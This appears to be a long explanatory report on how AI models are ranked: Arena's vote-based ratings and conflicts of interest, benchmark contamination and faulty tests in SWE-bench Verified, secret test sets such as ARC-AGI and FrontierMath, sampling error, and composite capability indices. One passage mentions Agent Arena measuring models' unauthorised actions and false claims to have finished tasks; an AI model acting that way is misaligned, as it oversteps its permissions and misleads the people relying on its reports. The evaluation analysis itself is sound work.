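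LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. The researchers had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list had 47. LMArena also promised to call a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the model's developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. If the old votes still count, the fresh votes would only partly correct a lucky score. With 3,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 after it, an 11-point advantage from luck would shrink only to about 6.6 points.

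### A company that ranks its customers

Arena remains free for visitors and makes its money from the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations that draw on feedback from its users, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put annualised revenue from this service at $100 million in June 2026, compared with $30 million for the whole company in January. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion when it raised another $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

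This is an obvious conflict of interest, though nobody has shown that a paying customer got a better rank. Arena can't easily influence what anonymous voters prefer, but it decides which models are paired, how often they appear and which biases to correct for, and each of these choices can move a rating by a few points.

Arena used that freedom in 2026. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* says that the site had been turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into battles between two random ones, and that it began counting the votes from these battles in May. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding, so they are probably closer to real work than what people type when they come to compare chatbots.

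The new votes also introduced two biases. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating formula, much as LMSYS had done for length.

Arena now also measures things other than preference. Since June, Agent Arena has ranked models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. In October, the company added an index of unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. A pleasant tone should help a model less on these measures than in preference votes.

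### Four models in first place

The table shows part of Arena's main text leaderboard for 23 to 29 November 2026, as IT之家 published it. The last column applies the rating formula to the difference between each model's rating and the leader's.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Leader's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51% |
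| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 54% |

Chiang and colleagues originally proposed ranking one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. By that rule, the first four models here tie for first place. Confirming that Carbon wins 51% of its matches against Argon would take about 19,000 votes between those two alone.

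Only three points separate sixth place from tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from eighth in IT之家's table for the previous week to seventh with the same rating, because Claude Fable 5.2 slipped by a point. Even the model in 30th place, Claude Opus 4.8, is 45 points behind the leader and should win 44% of matches between the two.

Arena scores have no maximum, but voters still struggle to separate the best models. One reason may be that most of these models answer ordinary prompts well. On harder tasks, the order is different and some of the gaps are much wider. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked eighth for text, came first that week in web development, and it led Agent Arena by more than eight percentage points. A company that wants an agent to write software would learn little from the text leaderboard.

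When models are this close, a handful of people can decide which comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched an older set of Arena data for the votes that most influenced the ranking. Removing two of them swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1 examine the two votes, and it judged both to be unlike what a typical user would prefer.

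The method searches for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Rankings based on language models' judgments were about as fragile as those based on human votes. The result is mainly a reason to be cautious about headlines that announce a new number one. Two votes couldn't overturn a lead of 100 points, but in November 2026 the top 30 models were all within 100 points of the leader.

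## Tests with hidden or newly written questions

Developers can't train a model on the prompts that Arena's visitors will type tomorrow. Benchmarks use fixed questions, but their organisers can get some of the same protection by keeping the questions secret or regularly writing new ones. A model may answer a public question correctly from memory, but to answer one that its developer has never seen, it must apply something it learned from other material.

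### A programming benchmark with public answers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before it was fixed, and has to write its own fix. The code must pass tests that the model doesn't see. But the reports, the tests and the human fixes are all on the internet, where AI developers collect training data.

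After SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024, launch announcements routinely reported models' scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark: models had seen answers in training, and many of the tests were faulty.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to try to elicit them, while another model judged how much the replies revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the task and a new rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers.

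GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that this setting was added around Django 4.1.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, and it published only strong examples. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. Knowing the history of Django is also useful to a programmer, even though that history contains answers to this test.

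OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the task didn't mention, so they rejected code that worked. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could pass these only by knowing or guessing what the faulty tests required, its score would otherwise be limited to about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

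### Who sees the questions, and when

Test designers have several ways to keep answers out of the training data:

| Design | Example | Who sees the questions | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten twins of public questions | GSM1k | The writers, and companies whose servers run the test | When the writers publish them |
| Questions replaced on a schedule | LiveBench | Everyone, after a delay | When models train on them, so new ones must follow |
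| Questions newer than the training data | LiveCodeBench | Everyone | When developers train a model on later data |
| Semi-private set | ARC-AGI leaderboard | The organisers, and companies whose servers run the test | Possibly a little with every test |
| Fully private set | ARC-AGI competition | A few trusted people | If one of them leaks it |

### Twins of old questions

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 many models did well on it, and some people suspected the models had memorised the answers. Researchers at the data company Scale AI therefore had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones on features such as the number of steps in the solution.

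Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. In the first version of the paper, the largest drop was 13 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and every model could solve many of the new problems.

The small drop for the leading models is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks. Suppose that a model can solve a share $a$ of new questions and has also memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the public ones. If the two sets are equally hard, then

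$$\text{public score} = m + (1-m)a, \qquad \text{gap} = m(1-a)$$

A model that has memorised 20% of the public answers and can solve half of the new questions scores 60% on the public set, 10 points higher than on the new one. A model that has memorised just as many answers but can solve 95% of the new questions scores 96% on the public set, only 1 point higher, because it could have solved nearly all of the memorised questions anyway. A comparison like GSM1k is therefore good at exposing weak models that look strong, but poor at showing whether a strong model saw the answers.

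Later in 2024, another group made GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of GSM8K problems with only the names and numbers changed. Models scored 1 to 9 points lower on it than on the original problems. When the group added a detail that looked relevant but wasn't, scores fell by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview. The second result suggests that some failures had little to do with memorised answers. An extra sentence could make those models fail a problem they would otherwise have solved, and a private copy of GSM8K in the original style might never have revealed this.

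Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and has kept others hidden from the start to check for overfitting. A model trained on the public questions should score higher on them than on the hidden ones. The formula applies here too, so the check will become less sensitive as models improve.

### New questions and dated questions

LiveBench takes many of its questions from recent material, such as maths competitions, news articles and research papers. When it started in 2024, the organisers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month and to delay publishing the newest ones. Training a model on last year's questions therefore does little to raise its score on this year's, unless the new questions closely resemble the old ones.

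Scores from different dates aren't comparable if the organisers have replaced the questions in between. If a model gets 75% in March and its successor gets 79% in September, the September questions may simply have been easier. To compare the two models, the organisers have to run the old one on the new questions, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

LiveCodeBench keeps its old questions but labels each programming problem with its publication date. To test a model whose training data ends in June, evaluators can count only the problems from July onwards. A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff would suggest contamination. The method depends on the developer reporting the right date and not adding newer material at a later stage of training. It also fails if the model can search the web during the test.

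Unsolved problems offer stronger protection because they have no known answer to leak. FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 open questions, requires a model to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. Thomas Bloom selected the problems, and Burnham explains that they are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The graders therefore don't need to know the answers.

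A problem on such a list can already have a forgotten solution. In 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems that Bloom had listed as open. Once a model's proof is public, later models may have been trained on it, so each solved problem leaves fewer to test them with.

### ARC-AGI's two secret sets

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether models can work out rules they haven't seen before. In the first two versions, the model sees a few examples of how one coloured grid changes into another and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The third consists of games without instructions.

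Each version of ARC-AGI has some public tasks and two secret sets. ARC-AGI-2's secret sets have 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two secret sets of 55 each, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*.

ARC Prize keeps the fully private set for its annual competition, in which entrants submit programs that can run offline, so the questions don't have to leave the organisers' control. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The entrants couldn't have memorised those tasks, so their programs must have become much better at this kind of puzzle.

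OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't hand over their leading models for an offline competition, so ARC Prize has to send the test tasks to the companies' servers. It uses the semi-private set for this. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and it turns off web search so that a model can't leak a task through a search query. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks could still leak over time, and it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

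A single model launch can expose hidden questions many times. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning levels with each of two harnesses, so the secret games went through OpenAI's servers in twelve configurations of one model. Outsiders have to trust the agreements because they can't inspect what the company stored.

ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. People are more likely to have trained on the public ones, so if the semi-private score catches up, someone may have trained on the semi-private tasks as well. But the gap also closes when a model can solve nearly all the tasks, so the comparison is least useful for the models that attract the most suspicion.

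The comparison also depends on how hard the two sets are. The public tasks are easier in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2's sets are closely matched, and ARC Prize accepts outside submissions only if the two scores are within 3 points of each other. On 120 tasks, 3 points is fewer than four tasks, so an honest submission could easily fail by chance.

### Who holds the FrontierMath answers

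Writing and maintaining a secret test takes money. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level maths, which is used to test OpenAI's own models.

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't mention OpenAI, because the contract required the company's permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced o3 that December, with a record score on the benchmark. Epoch AI then disclosed OpenAI's funding, but it didn't say that OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

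The dispute began in January 2025 on the forum LessWrong, under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI replied there that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training. OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. He believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

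Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI was still finishing those and would give OpenAI only the problem statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the start.

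This settled the argument about disclosure, but Epoch AI still states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. However, a verbal promise not to train on them is hard to check, and it doesn't obviously cover subtler uses, such as testing several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that scores best.

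The 50 held-out problems can detect only fairly blatant cheating. Suppose that a model can honestly solve half of the problems. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 points between its scores on the 250 problems with known solutions and the other 50:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{250} + \frac{0.25}{50}} \approx 0.15$$

By the earlier formula, a developer could have trained the model to memorise a quarter of the 250 solutions and produced a gap of only 12.5 points. For a model that can solve 94% of the problems without memorising them, memorising half of the solutions would add just 3 points. Having the statements of the other 50 problems could also help a developer a little, since it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

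### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

SWE-bench Verified is public, so anyone can look up OpenAI's examples of faulty tests and judge whether the complaint is fair. When a benchmark is secret, only the organisers and the few people they give access can do this.

In May 2026, about 18 months after FrontierMath came into use, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had reached 42% by the time the corrected version came out in June. According to backlist's AI news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order. The old ranking was therefore reasonably sound, although the scores understated the models' ability at maths.

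The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. These show outsiders what the problems look like, but they are far too few to estimate how many errors remain in the rest.

Wrong answers in the old key could help detect contamination. If a model confidently gives the same wrong answer as the key, and the mistake is hard to make independently, the model has probably seen the key. Publishing a few dozen of the discarded answers alongside the models' responses would let outsiders check this.

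### Secret tests that models have solved

Models can still make real progress on tests with hidden questions, as they have on FrontierMath. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In August 2025, he had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts.

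Some of that rise may come from the corrected answer key. In the extreme case where models could earn no credit on the flawed problems in 2025, a score of 40% on the whole set would mean solving $40/58$, or 69%, of the sound problems. A rise from 69% to 94% in nine months would still be large. Leaked solutions can't explain AI's success on problems that nobody had solved, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October.

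Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from earlier in 2026, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Results* shows three companies near the top by mid-November:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
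| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

A leak of the games is unlikely to be the main explanation, because it would have had to happen at three companies that all promised not to keep the data. GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest this. The model did far better with OpenAI's harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning, than with the standard one, which let it carry forward only its own notes. A model that had memorised the solutions should have needed much less help to keep track of a game.

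Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The organisers hide the test games but have to publish some examples, and a developer can make thousands more in the same style. A good score on a hidden set shows that a skill extends to new questions of the same kind, but not whether it extends to a different kind of task. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

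The top scores on ARC-AGI-2 are also too close to rank these three models. The gap between first and third is 2 points, and with 120 tasks the standard error of that gap is nearly 3 points. This fits the earlier finding that private benchmarks saturate too. Akhtar and colleagues argue that keeping questions secret stops helping once developers know what they are generally like, and recommend refreshing the questions or rotating hidden subsets.

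### A secret prompt of one's own

Anyone can keep a small hidden test, as Willison did with his flamingo on a unicycle. No company has a reason to prepare for a private prompt, which is an advantage over FrontierMath. Its owner can also check the answer key and choose tasks that matter for their own work. An accountant, for example, could use twenty old tax questions with known correct answers.

But twenty questions are very few. If two models score around 70%, the gap between them must be about 28 points before it is clearly more than luck. With 120 questions, 12 points would be enough. A single favourite prompt is an even smaller sample, no matter how many times its owner runs it.

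A private prompt is also semi-private at best, because using it sends it to the company that runs the model. ARC Prize has contracts that forbid companies from keeping its tasks, but an ordinary user has only the privacy settings. Some services train on conversations unless the user opts out. Pasting in the correct answer or telling the model where it went wrong reveals more than the prompt alone, so it is safer to do neither.

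Other people can't check a result if they can't see the prompt. Publishing the prompt lets them repeat the test, but the prompt is then no longer secret. One compromise is to publish a few of the twenty questions with every model's answers and keep the rest secret for the next launch.

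## Combining many tasks into one measure

Twenty different tax questions are a small sample, but they measure a model's ability at tax work better than one question asked twenty times. A model's success usually depends more on which task it gets than on luck from run to run, so repeating one task doesn't reduce the main source of uncertainty.

### More tasks or more runs

Suppose a tester picks $k$ tasks at random, runs each of them $n$ times and averages the results. The standard error of the average is the square root of its variance:

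$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{kn}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ measures how much the model's success rate varies from task to task, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

Take a model that succeeds half the time on average, with a task variance of 0.16 and a run variance of 0.09:

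| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.04 |

Running one task 100 times is almost useless for estimating this model's average score, because the result could easily be 10% or 90%. Running 100 tasks once each gives an error of 0.05, and running each of them 100 times reduces it only to 0.04.

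In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. Even with the runs they did, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard had scores too close to tell apart.

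The temperature was only 0.3, which makes a model's answers more alike, so repeating tasks could reduce noise more at other settings. But *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results.

Comparing two models on the same tasks helps, because tasks that are hard for both affect both scores. If the success rates of two models like the one above have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, the standard error of the gap between them on 100 tasks, run once each, is

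$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.16 \times (1 - 0.8) + 2 \times 0.09}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

On one task run 100 times, it is still about 0.26.

All of this assumes that the tester samples tasks from the range they care about. Castillo's 48 combinations of animals and vehicles give a good average for drawing animals on vehicles, and a thousand more would improve it, but none of them would show whether a model can fix a bug. The car wash question is even further from a random sample, because it became famous for models failing it.

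*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of model rankings based on nine benchmarks that test AI agents on work such as web browsing, customer service and programming. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. When all the tasks came from one benchmark, the projected reliability of a ranking across varied agent tasks was about 0.44. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised it to 0.75.

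In the formula, each benchmark has its own variance, which shrinks only when the tester adds more benchmarks. The choice of harness also adds variance. The data covered only two or three harnesses per benchmark, and infinitely many similar tasks would have raised a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.1. That figure is a projection from a statistical model, but the formula itself implies that adding similar tasks helps only up to a limit.

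### From BIG-bench to a single score

Two very broad suites came out in 2022. More than 400 people contributed to BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks on subjects including linguistics, biology and social bias. Later that year, a group at Stanford University published HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. The group tested 30 models on the same 16 core scenarios, which earlier developers had rarely done, and measured qualities such as robustness, bias and efficiency as well as accuracy.

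A table with dozens of columns is hard to use, so people summarise it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes how leaderboards such as HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard reduce thousands of answers to one score per benchmark, then combine those scores into one composite score for each model. Combining the scores assumes that the benchmarks have enough in common for the composite to be meaningful.

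By 2026, AI companies were using composite scores against their competitors. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, mocked Google in a post that included "gemini who?". According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), the new model had overtaken all of Google's on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Google's best was tenth.

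### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average is unfair when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only easy ones would score misleadingly high. Epoch AI's index accounts for this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

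$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
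| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. The online essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains how such differences can arise. A benchmark whose questions are equally hard is sensitive only within a narrow range of ability. Mixing difficulties widens that range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the result noisier.

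The formula resembles the one behind Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. Epoch AI can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link their tests. It can therefore put models from different years on one scale, even after the older tests have saturated.

However, a saturated test adds little information about the strongest models. One extra point of capability raises the expected score by $\alpha_b\, p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current score. On ARC-AGI, that is about 5 percentage points for a model scoring 50%, but only about 1 for a model scoring 95%. An error of 2 percentage points in the score therefore shifts the capability estimate by about 0.4 points for the first model and 2 points for the second.

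Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% range for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no range and every other model's range is relative to them.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists several weaknesses of the index. Developers can optimise for the component benchmarks. They can also publish only their best scores, though Epoch AI reduces this problem by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. A specialised model can also get a low score despite being excellent in its field.

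Epoch AI treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on its scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any existing measure has such units. The objection is sound, because the even spacing comes from the choice of formula, but it matters much less for judging which of two models is better than for claims about how fast AI is improving.

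### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It runs every model on the same tests and takes a weighted average. The version in use since November 2026 has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total. The table is based on Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Evaluation | Kind of work | Tasks | Runs of each | Weight |
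|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across office apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Command-line scientific research | 70 | 3 | 15% |
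| | CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-written questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

AA-Omniscience counts twice, with a 10% weight for accuracy and a 5% weight for a low hallucination rate, meaning that the model seldom answers wrongly when it doesn't know. AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000.

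The suite has more than 5,000 tasks, but most of them carry little weight. FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench evaluations, CritPt and AA-Briefcase together account for 65% of the weight but only 399 of the tasks. Each CritPt problem is worth 0.25 points on the index, while each AA-Omniscience question is worth 0.005 points.

This limits the precision of the total. With the invented variances from the start of this section and the same correlation of 0.8 between models, the standard error of the gap between two models would be about 1.3 index points. The real scoring rules are more complicated, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a one-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

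### One general factor?

A composite score makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as maths and coding.

Researchers summarise such correlations with factor analysis or principal component analysis. Both look for a weighted combination of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between models. If every pair of $m$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

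$$\frac{1 + (m-1)r}{m}$$

Unrelated benchmarks would give it only $1/m$. With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the share is about 75%.

Several studies have found that one factor accounts for most of the variance in AI models' benchmark results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounted for 75% in Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, although its test for further factors allowed up to three. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The equivalent figure for tests of human abilities is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

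Krakauer's own figure was 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks. But the models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the reasoning models of late 2024 and after, and almost any test would put those in the same order. When the models were split into narrower periods and compared on four benchmarks, the share was 92% for those from 2023 to early 2024 and 64% for those from late 2024 onwards. Models may have become more specialised, but the difference could also be due to chance, since the later group had only four models.

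The share also depends on the tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The share was 85.5% on tests judged by a language model and 73.6% on tests scored by formula. This gap may exist because the two sets contained different tests, but a judge's taste could also plausibly make the scores agree more than the underlying abilities do. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models tasks from human psychology, and the first component explained only 39% of the variance.

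An early analysis of HELM found no single dominant factor either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% of the variance the benchmarks shared.

### What the second factor looks like

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation left after removing the general component, which accounted for about half of the variance in its data. Models that scored high on the second component did well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly on vision and the hardest maths. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

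The component was only borderline significant, and the analysis used estimates for many missing scores. Krakauer's second factor was different and seemed to separate tests that reward a long search for an answer, such as hard maths and science, from tests that reward broad recall. So the studies agree fairly well that a large general factor exists, but not on what the next factor is.

The general factor also doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" case, one ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once.

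The difference matters to anyone using a composite score to predict performance on an unusual task. The prediction should be good in the deep case, but in the contingent case a model may be excellent at everything its developer worked on and mediocre at a task the developer never considered. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at maths as a by-product.

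In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The structure that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Making a model larger usually raised its scores, but some gains on one benchmark came with losses on another. Many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

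### Could one good task stand in for many?

Because the general factor is large, performance on any task that depends on it should give some evidence about performance on all the others. But a viral test is weaker evidence than the correlations above suggest. Those correlations are between whole benchmarks, most of which average over many questions, and a single task is much more exposed to the quirks of each model.

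The earlier example gives an idea of how much. If two models' success rates correlate at 0.8 across tasks, a fifth of the task variance, or 0.032, is peculiar to each model. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the models' true averages. Even with unlimited runs, the correlation between their success rates on one typical task and their averages is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 0.032}}$$

For models released over several years, whose averages might have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this gives 0.75. For rival models released at about the same time, with a standard deviation of 2 points, it gives 0.11. The same task can therefore be a decent guide to progress over years but nearly useless for choosing between current models, which fits the pelican test's record.

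A well-chosen task would have a smaller peculiar part. If that part were 0.01, the two correlations would rise to 0.89 and 0.20, so even a well-chosen task would be a poor way to compare close rivals. Choosing one also requires knowing which task tracks the average, and the only way to find that out is to run a broad suite on many models first.

Some kinds of task indicate a model's overall performance better than others. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, found that which model was tested explained 66.7% of the variance in scores on language-understanding tasks. On text-generation tasks, models' overall averages typically differed by about 6 points, while a model's score on any one benchmark differed by about 12 points from what its average would predict. A single generation task, which is what most viral tests are, would therefore be a poor guide to a model's overall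 performance on such tasks.

### The same model at 40 and at 10

Inkling Small, a model from Thinking Machines, has less than a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Inkling. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave it 40 on the index, against 41 for Inkling. The two models reached these similar totals with quite different results on the individual tests. The table combines those results with the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June with that version of the index.

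| Evaluation | Weight | Inkling Small | Inkling | Effect on Inkling Small's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer support | 14% | 15% | 24% | −1.26 |
| Factual accuracy | 8% | 31% | 40% | −0.72 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 32% | 30% | +0.24 |
| Scientific coding | 8% | 49% | 46% | +0.24 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 4% | 43% | 37% | +0.24 |
| Research-level physics | 6% | 8% | 5% | +0.18 |
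| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 89% | 87% | +0.12 |
| Command-line tasks | 16% | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Two large deficits lowered Inkling Small's total by almost 2 points, and five small gains raised it by about 1. The remaining 26% of the weight was on office work, where it was slightly ahead, and on long documents. The totals would have badly misled a bank choosing a model for its help desk.

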